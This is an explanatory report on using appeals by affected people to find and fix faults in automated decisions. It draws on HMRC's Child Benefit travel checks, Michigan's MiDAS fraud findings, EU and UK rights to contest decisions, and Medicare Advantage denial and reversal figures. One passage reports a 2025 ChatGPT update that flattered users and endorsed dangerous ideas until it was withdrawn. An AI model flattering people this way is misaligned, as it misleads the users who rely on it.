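# Mass Appeals by Affected People as a Check on Automated Decisions

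## What it means to use appeals as oversight

Governments and companies use software to decide, or all but decide, who receives a benefit, who owes a debt, which insurance claims to pay and what grade a student gets. People who believe such a decision is wrong can usually object, complain, appeal or go to court. These procedures exist mainly to correct individual cases, but a large number of appeals is also a record, made by the people affected, of where the software fails. Using appeals as oversight means searching that record for faults in the system and then fixing them.

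A British case from 2025 went through the whole process. That August, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, began comparing its Child Benefit records with Home Office data on travel in and out of the country. Entitlement normally ends after more than eight weeks abroad. Around 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending. One person the comparison flagged worked at a Tesco supermarket. HMRC wanted him to prove that he lived in the UK, and he faced a 70-question form, according to *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, a report by the Belfast news site The Detail. HMRC already held his records from Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system through which employers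 report wages, and these would have shown that he was living in the UK.

### The chain from decision to repair

Six steps separate a wrong decision like this one from a repaired system. First, the person has to learn of the decision. The database entry has to result in a letter, ideally one that gives reasons and explains how to ask for a review. This step can fail without anyone noticing, because people do not always know that software has judged them (European Data Protection Supervisor, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

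The person then has to recognize, from the letter and what they know about their own life, that the decision may be wrong. This was easy for the Tesco worker, since he knew which country he lived in. Someone whom a bank has refused because of a credit score has no such obvious fact to check the score against.

To appeal is to act on the suspicion by asking somebody to review and change a particular decision. An appeal need not be a formal document. The Tesco worker asked to speak to a manager, and HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants between August 2025 and February 2026, though not every call will have been an appeal.

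A reviewer (an official, a tribunal, a court or another piece of software) considers the request and the evidence and rules on that one case. HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries. By the end of December it had resumed payment in 17,048 of them, or 72%, its most senior official told MPs, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). That is not an exact count of the mistakes, because some of the other 6,746 families may have been entitled to the money and never replied.

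The next step is pooling, in which somebody compares many appeals and their outcomes to look for a common cause. *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* (Dunton, 2026) explained that the cause here was a missing check. HMRC had consulted PAYE data early in the process in a 2024 pilot, but omitted that stage from the version it rolled out. Families in Northern Ireland helped to make the pattern visible because so many of them had flown home through Dublin. Dublin is in another country, so the Home Office data contained a departure and no return. At least some of the pooling happened outside HMRC, in the press. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* described hundreds of Northern Irish households in this position, and later families across Britain.

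Pooling appeals produces a diagnosis, which someone with authority over the system then has to act on. HMRC stopped opening new enquiries in October 2025 to deal with the problems. It began a second rollout in March 2026, and the NAO found that this rollout included changes HMRC had made in response to the problems.

### Systems and their errors

From here on, "automated decision system" means software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about individual people. It may apply fixed rules or a model that has learned from data. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule-based example, a tool called Avola in an unnamed Dutch city. Avola encodes the legal conditions for welfare benefits as rules, and caseworkers consult it when they decide whether an applicant is eligible. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham,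 England, deployed in 2017, instead learned from past custody cases to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending.

A person signs the decision in both examples, but both tools still fit the definition. Durham's officers frequently followed the model's recommendation, according to EDPS, and a caseworker who believes Avola simply applies the law has little reason to doubt it. The difference between the two designs matters more once someone appeals. An appellant or a lawyer can in principle identify the clause that was coded wrongly in a rule engine, but a learned model may have no such clause, only a tendency to misjudge a certain sort of person.

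Errors can also be isolated or systematic, and this decides how much an appeal can reveal. An isolated error comes from something particular to one case. A systematic error comes from a fault in the rule, the data or the model, and produces the same kind of wrong decision for many people. Suppose Avola draws on an out-of-date record and the city refuses someone a benefit. If the applicant forgot to report a change of circumstances, the error is isolated. If a server fault has stopped the records from updating, the error is systematic and other applicants are getting the same refusal, but the refusal letter may be worded exactly as it would be for an isolated error.

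The HMRC case shows how isolated errors can become systematic. Travel records have gaps, for example when someone flies home through Dublin or nobody logs a crossing. While officials checked payroll data early on, they could catch the resulting errors before anyone was harmed. Without that check, the gaps led to thousands of letters. The Tesco worker could see that HMRC was wrong about him, but he could not tell from his own letter whether he was the only one or one of 17,000.

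Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) base their proposal in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* on this limit. They argue that an accumulation of similar bad experiences may imply a fault in the system, though one alone does not. They want the people an AI system affects to be able to file reports about it, and an administrator to combine those reports over time and decide in advance what kind of pattern will trigger action. To their knowledge, no public scheme of this kind is in mainstream use for AI.

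### Why a remedy is not yet oversight

When a reviewer restores a payment, the person who appealed has a remedy. Appeals serve as oversight only if the system also stops making the same mistake, including for people who never complained. Appeals can easily provide the remedy without the oversight, because the reviewer's job is to judge whether the decision was right, not whether the rule behind it is. In many procedures, the reviewer would have no power to change the rule anyway.

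Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2019), in *Designing for Contestation*, found the same division of labour in Australian administrative law, which they took as a model for challenges to algorithms. Reviews and tribunals there give redress to individuals, while the Ombudsman, a public official who investigates complaints against government, can look into systemic faults that no single case would show. Lyons and colleagues likewise expected that a right to contest algorithmic decisions would get individual decisions reviewed but might not reveal a bias inside the algorithm. They thought an audit would be better suited to finding one.

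In the Dutch city of Avola, complaints about welfare decisions might never lead to a correction of the software used in them. A complaint goes to the relevant department and then to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city's own assessment of the tool's effect on fundamental rights contained no error figures, and when asked about them, officials wrote that error was "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". From this, de Troya and colleagues constructed a scenario in which caseworkers settle complaints one at a time and nobody adds them up, so nobody asks the developer for a correction and the fault stays in the software. They inferred this hazard from documents and from work with eight participants. They did not find people whom Avola had wrongly refused, but without a count of errors the city could not easily show that there were none.

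Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts from averaged income, people won appeals while the scheme carried on. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the reviewers themselves applied the faulty rule for a long time.

Appeals become a form of oversight, and not only a remedy, when one person's case can benefit the next person. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) makes this point about requests for government information. mySociety, a British charity, runs a website where people file such requests and the requests become public, so someone with the same question may find it already answered. Similarly, one family's appeal should save another family from having to make the same one. This can also reduce an agency's workload, since an agency that corrects a fault after the first hundred appeals does not have to hear the next ten thousand.

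### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists studied a version of this problem long before automated decisions were common. In a 1984 article, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued that the US Congress did supervise federal agencies, although some of their colleagues thought it neglected this duty. They argued that Congress seldom used "police patrols", in which legislators inspect a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. It preferred "fire alarms", which are rules and procedures that allow citizens and interest groups to notice violations and complain.

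McCubbins and Schwartz had several reasons for thinking it sensible for Congress to prefer complaints to patrols, its own routine checks. People who complain do the work of finding out what went wrong, so Congress spends little or nothing to get the information, as *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) explains the argument. A patrol covers only a sample and may spend most of its time on decisions with nothing wrong in them, while a complaint identifies a place and a victim. Legislators also often write their goals so vaguely that it is hard to say what counts as a violation until somebody objects. *Monitor the monitor*, a Millennium Post newspaper column on the theory, notes that a member of Congress who answers a complaint can take public credit for it. Officials may also behave better because they expect complaints, even if nobody makes one.

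Much of this carries over to automated systems. The NAO's investigation of HMRC was a patrol, and the calls from angry parents were alarms. The alarms came first, in autumn 2025, and the NAO published its findings in June 2026. The calls also contained information missing from HMRC's main measure, the ratio of savings to spending. HMRC estimated that the travel-data project returned £14 for every £1 it cost, when the Cabinet Office and the Treasury usually expect at least £3 from work against fraud and error. The project looked like a success on that measure, which leaves out the evenings families lost to a 70-question form.

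In McCubbins and Schwartz's fire-alarm theory, complaints go to Congress, which has authority over the agency and can rewrite its instructions. An ordinary appeal goes to the agency that made the decision, or to a tribunal that can rule only on that case. It works as a fire alarm only if somebody passes it on, along with similar appeals, to a person who can change the system. Most of the difficulties with using appeals as oversight arise at this step or concern who appeals at all.

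### What to hope for and what to doubt

One reason for optimism is that affected people have information the system lacks. The Tesco worker knew where he had slept for the past year, and a Belfast mother knew why her flight had landed in Dublin. Dai and colleagues argue that such reports reveal "unknown unknowns", failures that the designers did not think to test for. They give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained online that it now flattered them and endorsed dangerous ideas, and about a week later the company withdrew the update. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the example is limited because the problem suited social media. Complaints about a less dramatic fault affecting a few hundred people would not have spread like that.

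The other reason to use appeals as oversight is that many people are affected and they have an incentive to act. No inspectorate could assign a person to each of 23,794 enquiries, but each one involved a household with money at stake.

However, many people never appeal. Sarah Myers West, a researcher, surveyed 519 social media users about content removal and found that 245 had chosen not to contest it. Some did not know how or expected no reply, as Lyons and colleagues recount. The share may not be the same for more serious decisions, such as stopping a benefit, but the problem still applies. If the people who stay silent differ from those who complain, the complaints will give a distorted picture of where errors occur, and the errors may be worst where few people complain.

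People contest wrongful denials, but hardly anyone contests a wrongful approval, which is an error in their favour. As Cameron and Gordon put it, students complain about a grade that is too low but not about one that is too high. HMRC ran its travel checks for this reason. It estimated fraud and error in Child Benefit at £270 million in 2024–25, or 2.0% of spending on the benefit, and could not expect the families receiving that money to report it. Finding wrongful approvals takes some kind of patrol, such as these checks.

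The remaining doubt is that many appeals are unfounded, which makes each one less useful as a warning. A person can sincerely believe that a correct decision is wrong, or can appeal simply because appealing is easy. If too many appeals are unfounded, the people who review them may learn to ignore them, the "boy who cried wolf" problem that Cameron and Gordon describe in the US courts. Complaints can also make the decisions themselves worse. In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, the economist Canice Prendergast (2003) showed with a formal model that officials who fear complaints may give people what they ask for whether or not they should have it, and that the organisation's best response can include ignoring some legitimate complaints.

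Cheap AI drafting has made that proportion urgent. An article in Computer Weekly reported that an AI agent could write and submit an appeal over a council tax band, which sets a British household's local tax, with one click and for about 12p. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 surges in demand across 11 jurisdictions that officials or reputable outside sources attribute to AI, and calls such surges "agentic flooding" when they strain the service. Some German social courts, which hear benefit disputes, blame AI-generated claims for most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. The collection cannot show how much of any surge AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. Still, the mechanism is clear. A chatbot can explain a confusing letter and write the reply, which helps a person through the early steps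 of the chain, but the reviewer at the next step has no more time than before.

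## Notice, reasons and the right to challenge a decision

The families whose Child Benefit HMRC stopped knew that HMRC suspected they had left the country. Many people affected by automated decisions know much less about the reasons for them.

An appeal depends on the person knowing four things: that there has been a decision, that software made or largely determined it, what data and rule it rested on, and how and by when to object. People who are not told of a decision find out when money disappears from their pay, often after the deadline. People who do not know that software was involved can still appeal, but they will probably take the error for a clerk's slip and have no reason to ask whether others got the same letter. Innocent people who do not know the data and the rule can do little more than protest, because they cannot tell which payslip would settle the matter. People who have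 good grounds but do not know the deadline may appeal too late.

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations to the US government, calls for notice to both the individual and the public. The individual notice should let a person or their advocate understand how the decision was made and what they must present to contest it. Agencies should notify the public before they adopt a system, so that people can challenge the system itself before it wrongs large numbers of them.

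### How MiDAS inferred fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency failed on almost all of these points between October 2013 and August 2015, when it used new software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to detect dishonest claims for unemployment benefits. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described MiDAS as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion in a lawsuit by five of the accused. The software followed "logic trees", branching rules that the agency had written and a contractor, Fast Enterprises, had coded.

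MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with the benefits a person had claimed. When the two seemed to conflict, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to answer, and those who used the post had 14. If they did not answer, MiDAS by default found that they had committed fraud, which in law meant knowingly and intentionally misleading the agency. MiDAS had no way of determining intent. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional.

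Some of the conflicts arose only because of how the agency averaged wages. When it had no weekly breakdown of someone's wages, it spread them evenly over the quarter. Suppose a woman earns a total of $6,500 in January and February, loses her job and claims benefits in March. Averaged over 13 weeks, her wages are $500 a week, so she appears to have worked throughout March. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, had recommended this method for cases where the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. Khadija Cole, one of the five, received a notice listing her earnings as exactly $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. The agency demanded $4,706 in benefits and $18,824 in penalties, four times as much. Cole later admitted fraud in a consent judgment during her bankruptcy, so no judge tested those figures at a hearing.

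CSG had also advised the agency to have an examiner review the software's recommendations, and to make clear on the questionnaire that it concerned fraud and what the evidence was. The agency's new form made neither point clear. Staff handled some cases, but they applied the same logic trees as the software.

### How the notices failed

The questionnaire opened with "A question of eligibility and/or qualification has been raised on this claim". It did not identify the question and gave no warning that not responding would count as fraud. The notice that followed contained a conclusion without grounds: "Your actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information to obtain benefits". A separate notice, with the same title and form number, explained why the agency thought it had paid too much. In 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan held in *Cahoo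 v. Fast Enterprises LLC* that the questionnaire and the fraud notice did not adequately inform people of the fraud accusation. It noted that adding a basic reason to a pre-written form would have cost the agency little.

Many people also never saw the forms, or did not see them in time. MiDAS reviewed old claims, so it often wrote to people who had stopped receiving benefits long before and had no reason to check the agency's website or report a change of address. Patti Jo Cahoo last drew benefits in June 2013. The agency sent the questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, with a generic email asking her to look there. A year later, because she had not replied, it found that she had committed fraud and charged her $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. Michelle Davison's first notice came back to the agency as undeliverable. She phoned the agency with a new address the next month,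 but it did not resend the questionnaire. She learned of the fraud finding when the federal tax authority withheld her refund, and won a late appeal in 2017.

A claimant had 30 days to appeal. The notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. After 30 days MiDAS issued a demand for payment, then intercepted tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of the person's wages. Silence therefore counted against people twice, as evidence of fraud and then as acceptance of the finding. Robodebt similarly put the burden of proof on the accused.

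The individual cases are more complicated than this account suggests. Claimants had agreed to keep their addresses up to date and to check their accounts. Somebody opened Cahoo's account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and she testified that she might not have read what was there. The court dismissed the claim of another plaintiff, Hyon Pak, because he had not shown a constitutional injury.

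Even a prompt appeal did not always stop collection. In December 2014 Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 and protested online within the deadline. The hearing office returned the case to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. That September the agency accepted that he had done nothing wrong and gave the money back, as the Michigan Supreme Court recounted in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

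### What the review found

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The cases involved about 40,000 people. The agency later reviewed the findings in stages.

| Findings reviewed | Cases | Reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, reviewed by the end of 2016 | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Computer with some staff involvement, reviewed by May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
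| People with a fraud penalty who had not appealed, final result, August 2017 | more than 62,000 | about 44,000 | 70% |

The figures for the computer's own decisions come from the Associated Press (2017). The well-known 93% applies only to those decisions, according to another Associated Press report (2017). The figures for cases with staff involvement are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the final count is in the Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). The final row has a wider scope than the other two and probably overlaps with them.

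A reversal does not prove that the person was honest. In the averaging cases, the agency reversed its finding unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and it had trouble getting employers to do so. Some people whose findings were reversed may therefore have claimed for weeks they worked. But the agency had accused them of fraud, and fined many of them, without evidence that could support the finding.

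The last row matters most for using appeals as oversight. None of the people in it had appealed, yet the agency later decided that it had been wrong in about 44,000 of their cases, or seven in ten. The absence of an appeal was therefore not a reliable sign that a decision was sound.

Judges upheld the agency in only 8% of the fraud appeals that did arrive, and dismissed, reversed, modified or sent back the rest, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), a local television report on the state auditor's findings. The backlog of all unemployment appeals reached more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. The agency's director ordered staff to switch off automatic fraud findings that August, after employees told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Meanwhile, the fund that received penalties and interest from the agency's findings grew from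 a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the state legislature took $10 million of it to help balance the budget.

### The lawsuits and the settlement

The review came partly out of litigation. In *Zynda v. Arwood*, a federal case against agency officials, the state agreed to suspend collection and re-examine the findings it had made under the automated system. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, pressed for the review to cover every case, and the state later passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer had identified. These changes repaired the system and reached people who had never complained.

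Getting damages was harder. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) gave two agency supervisors immunity. By then the trial judge had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, which left four individuals. None of them had been receiving benefits when the state accused them, and it took their money months or years later, after sending notices and giving them a chance to appeal. Without deciding whether the forms were unconstitutional, the appeals court held that no earlier case had made it clear to the supervisors that forms like these were inadequate in this situation.

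Bauserman sued the state agency in Michigan state court. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could claim money from the state for violating their constitutional rights, unless they had another adequate remedy. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement that October, and the Court of Claims gave final approval in January 2024, according to the state's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

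About 3,200 people were to share the $20 million settlement, Bridge Michigan (2024) reported. The agency blamed computer errors for about 40,000 wrongful accusations, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). Most of those wrongly accused fell outside the settlement, which covered only people whom the state had first forced to pay on or after 9 March 2015. Karl Williams, one of the original plaintiffs, had already lost his place in the case because he had not filed within six months of the state first taking his property.

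### Legal rights in December 2026

Michigan's claimants had to rely on the general guarantee of due process in the US and state constitutions, whereas the European Union has rights specific to automated decisions. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Other articles entitle people to know that such decisions are being made and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

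The word "solely" allowed organisations to add a person at the end of the process and claim that the article did not apply. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Fast Enterprises and CSG used a similar defence in Michigan, arguing that human examiners had decided most of the plaintiffs' cases.

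In Case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Showing her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a mathematical formula would not. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, a regulator or court must see it and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

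These rights belong to individuals and mostly produce individual remedies. A data protection regulator that receives a complaint can investigate the system behind it, but Article 22 does not require an organisation to count the decisions people contest or look for a common cause.

The EU's AI Act adds two rights. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a "high-risk" AI system can ask the organisation using it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes many uses in public benefits, credit and education. Article 86 does not itself entitle anyone to a new decision. Article 85 lets anyone who believes somebody has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The authority must take complaints into account in its inspections, but complaining does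 not guarantee any change in the person's own case.

The Act's main rules for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit. Articles 85 and 86 are in a different chapter from the delayed rules. But Article 86 covers only systems classed as high-risk, and the classification rules are among those delayed, so it may be of little practical use before December 2027.

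The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with provisions that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in most circumstances, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act also requires organisations to handle data protection complaints, and it gives ministers a power to make them report how many they receive. If ministers use that power, regulators could use the figures to help decide which organisations to investigate.

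From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their software uses in decisions that could significantly affect people, and what kinds of decisions these are. The duty also covers software that substantially and directly contributes to a decision a person makes. It does not entitle affected people to individual notice, reasons or an appeal. However, journalists, advocates and regulators can use the policies to find out that a system exists without first finding someone it has harmed. This disclosure is more public than anything Article 22 requires, but it falls well short of the US rules that require some health insurers to publish how often they deny requests.

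### Choices in designing a right to contest

A legislature that wants to let people challenge automated decisions has to choose how much of the procedure to write down. Article 22 of the GDPR is an open standard. It lets people contest a decision but sets no deadline for the answer and no test for the reviewer to apply. An open standard can suit both a bank and a welfare office, but it leaves the organisation being challenged to work out most of the details.

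Older American laws on private disputes are more exact. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974, a cardholder has 60 days to report an error in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and settle the dispute within two billing cycles. Until then, it may not try to collect the disputed amount, and a similar rule would have let Bauserman keep his tax refund.

The details of a procedure also determine who is harmed by a mistake while a dispute is being resolved. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 encourages websites to remove material promptly when a copyright owner complains. The person who posted it can object, and the site then normally restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. Because complaining is easy and leaving the material up is legally risky for the site, sites tend to remove it, and it stays down unless the person who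 posted it objects. A welfare agency faces a similar choice about whether to continue payments during an appeal. Continuing them protects people from wrongful denials, but it also gives people with weak cases a reason to appeal, which matters more as appeals become easier to write.

None of these laws requires the organisation to look for patterns in the disputes. Landau and colleagues would require the agency running a system to monitor the number and nature of challenges, and to treat a high rate as a possible reason to redesign the system or shut it down.

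### What an explanation can reveal

Reasons help people appeal one sort of error, a mistake about facts they know themselves, such as their wages, address or family. If a notice lists the facts that the software used, the person can check them. If Michigan had put its weekly wage figures at the front of the questionnaire, the woman who lost her job in February would have seen $500 listed for each week of March and known at once that the figures were false.

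She would not have known why. An averaged wage would have looked to her like a typing error, and she would probably have sent in her last payslip and asked for a correction. The agency's review gives a rough measure of how much this limits what an explanation can do. Of the reversals in cases with staff involvement, 72% came from averaging wages over the quarter, so the same faulty rule had harmed about 5,000 people in that group alone. Another 15% came from information that the agency obtained by contacting the claimant, which a clear question might have drawn out at the start. Better notices could have helped each person whose wages were averaged to contest their own finding, but someone still had to notice that the findings had a common cause. The US Department of Labor, which monitors state unemployment agencies, eventually disallowed the averaging.

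*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work that separates explanations of how a system reached a result from explanations of why the result is right. According to that work, only the second kind fully supports a challenge. "You did not return the form within 14 days, and we treat that as fraud" accurately describes MiDAS. A claimant who had not returned the form could find no false statement in it, and would see the fault only if they knew that the law requires intent and that a missing form does not establish it. A notice that cited the legal provision behind each step would let a lawyer or advice worker compare the step with the rule, even if most recipients could not do so themselves.

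Giving people reasons may also matter less than giving them access to a reviewer who asks for evidence. Michigan's notices were terrible, but judges rarely upheld the fraud finding in cases that reached them. The agency could not prove intent in a hearing, regardless of what the claimant had understood beforehand. For those claimants, the serious damage came earlier, from notices that arrived late or not at all.

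Decisions made by learned models are even harder to challenge. Suppose a lender's model marks down anyone who has moved house in the past year, because of a flaw in its training data. The lender tells a rejected applicant that the application would have succeeded with three years at the same address, which is the kind of explanation the EU court had in mind. The applicant checks the record, sees that the date of the move is correct and concludes that the decision was harsh but accurate. To discover that the model is wrong about people who move, somebody would have to compare many movers' scores with their later repayment records, which the lender may have but the applicant does not.

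## Who appeals, and what the reversal rate shows

Michigan learned how many people it had wrongly accused among those who did not appeal only because it reviewed their cases. Few organisations do this, so outsiders who want to know how often a system is wrong usually have to work from the appeal rate, the share of adverse decisions that people appeal, and the reversal rate, the share of those appeals that succeed. The best published figures come from American health insurance.

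US health insurers require doctors to get approval before providing certain treatments, a check known as prior authorization. It applies to at least some services for 99% of people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers a fixed amount per member, which gives them a reason to refuse expensive care. Insurers say the check prevents waste.

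### Two sets of figures

Medicare Advantage insurers report their denials and appeals to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. KFF, a health policy research organisation, analysed the reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers decided nearly 53 million prior authorisation requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019. Of the 2024 appeals, 80.7% succeeded at least partly.

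The figures for 2025 come from a different source. A 2024 federal rule requires many insurers to post their denial and reversal rates on their websites every year, starting in March 2026. It covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and the federally run marketplace where people buy their own policies under the Affordable Care Act. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) put the reversal rate at 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans and 43% in the marketplace.

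The Medicare Advantage reversal rates for 2024 (80.7%) and 2025 (67%) were calculated differently, so the drop does not show that appeals became harder to win. The 2024 data cover the whole programme, whereas the 2025 data cover only the largest insurers and leave out appeals over urgent requests. KFF also weighted the 2025 averages by each insurer's membership, because it did not have the number of appeals. This gives more weight to insurers with few appeals for their size, such as Kaiser Permanente, whose members appealed only 1.6% of denials in 2024. Kaiser reversed 40% of appealed denials in 2025, the lowest share among the six Medicare Advantage insurers KFF examined.

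The 2024 rule also requires only percentages. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of appeals may have rejected all of them or received none. Without the number of appeals, nobody can calculate an appeal rate for 2025, and the reversal rate means little without the appeal rate. CMS has proposed making insurers publish the counts too, but not broken down by type of treatment.

### How much of this is automated

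Nobody outside the insurers knows how many of the 4.1 million denials began with software. State insurance regulators surveyed 93 health insurers about AI, and Humphreys (2025) summarised the answers in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*. Of the 76 that sell individual policies, 52 said they were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, and nine said they were using or exploring it to deny them. The survey did not cover Medicare Advantage.

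UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, is defending a class action over its subsidiary naviHealth, which handles requests for care after a hospital stay. The plaintiffs say that it used faulty AI to deny claims. The company replies that medical directors make the coverage decisions, according to *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans* (Snowbeck, 2026). Each of the three largest insurers told a Senate investigation the same thing. But the investigation also documented ways in which employees may have been under pressure to follow the software's recommendations, according to a July 2026 letter from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, worry that software can also influence doctors more subtly.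 If it picks out the evidence and writes the summary, the doctor who signs the denial may start with the software's answer in mind.

Some of these denials therefore probably come from automated decision systems and others do not. A bill before Congress would make Medicare Advantage insurers report how many requests they approve or deny with such systems. Until insurers report this, the figures are evidence of how people respond to denials in general. The arithmetic below is the same whether a clerk or a model made the first decision.

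### Working out the error rate

In 2024, people appealed 11.5% of denials and won 80.7% of those appeals. Multiplying the two gives 9.3%, so appeals reversed about 380,000 of the 4.1 million denials. Nobody appealed the other 88.5%, about 3.6 million. Call the share of these unappealed denials that were also wrong *e*. If every reversal corrected an error and every denial that survived an appeal was sound, then:

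total error rate = 9.3% + 88.5% × *e*

If *e* is zero, meaning that everyone with a good case appealed, about 9% of denials were wrong. If *e* is 10%, 18% were wrong. If people who did not appeal had cases as good as those of people who did, *e* equals the reversal rate, and 80.7% of denials were wrong. The published figures are therefore compatible with 380,000 wrongful denials or with 3.3 million.

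The upper end is probably too high, because doctors and patients tend to appeal their stronger cases. Figures from traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, fit this. In 2022 people appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. For non-emergency ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% of denials and won 26.3% of the appeals. But among the big Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate and the lowest reversal rate, so a low appeal rate does not reliably mean that people appealed only strong cases.

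The only way to find *e* is to examine denials that nobody appealed. Michigan did this and found that *e* was about 70%. The Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG), which audits federal health programmes, did something similar for Medicare Advantage. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) covers a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Specialists in Medicare's rules checked the files. When a case depended on medical judgment, the auditors counted the denial as a problem only if a panel of three doctors agreed that the patient needed the treatment.

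The auditors estimated that 13.3% of the denials met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 19.3%. Only 2.8% of denials both met the rules and had been reversed within three months, so roughly four in five patients with a valid request still had no approval by then. Every valid request in the sample that someone had appealed had succeeded, but most people had not appealed. If people appealed about 7.5% of denials, as they did across the programme that year, then *e* was about 11%.

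Appeals had similar outcomes in Michigan and in Medicare Advantage. Michigan's judges upheld the agency in 8% of fraud appeals, and Medicare Advantage insurers upheld fewer than 20% of the denials that people appealed in 2019. Yet *e* was about 70% in Michigan and 11% in Medicare Advantage. A high reversal rate is good evidence of problems with the decisions people appeal, but poor evidence about the decisions they don't appeal.

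The 13.3% figure also has limits. Some insurers had applied extra medical criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before an MRI scan, and CMS's guidance was too vague for the auditors to tell whether this was allowed. CMS clarified in 2023 that insurers could not be more restrictive than traditional Medicare. The sample also comes from one week in 2019, and insurers' denial rate has since risen.

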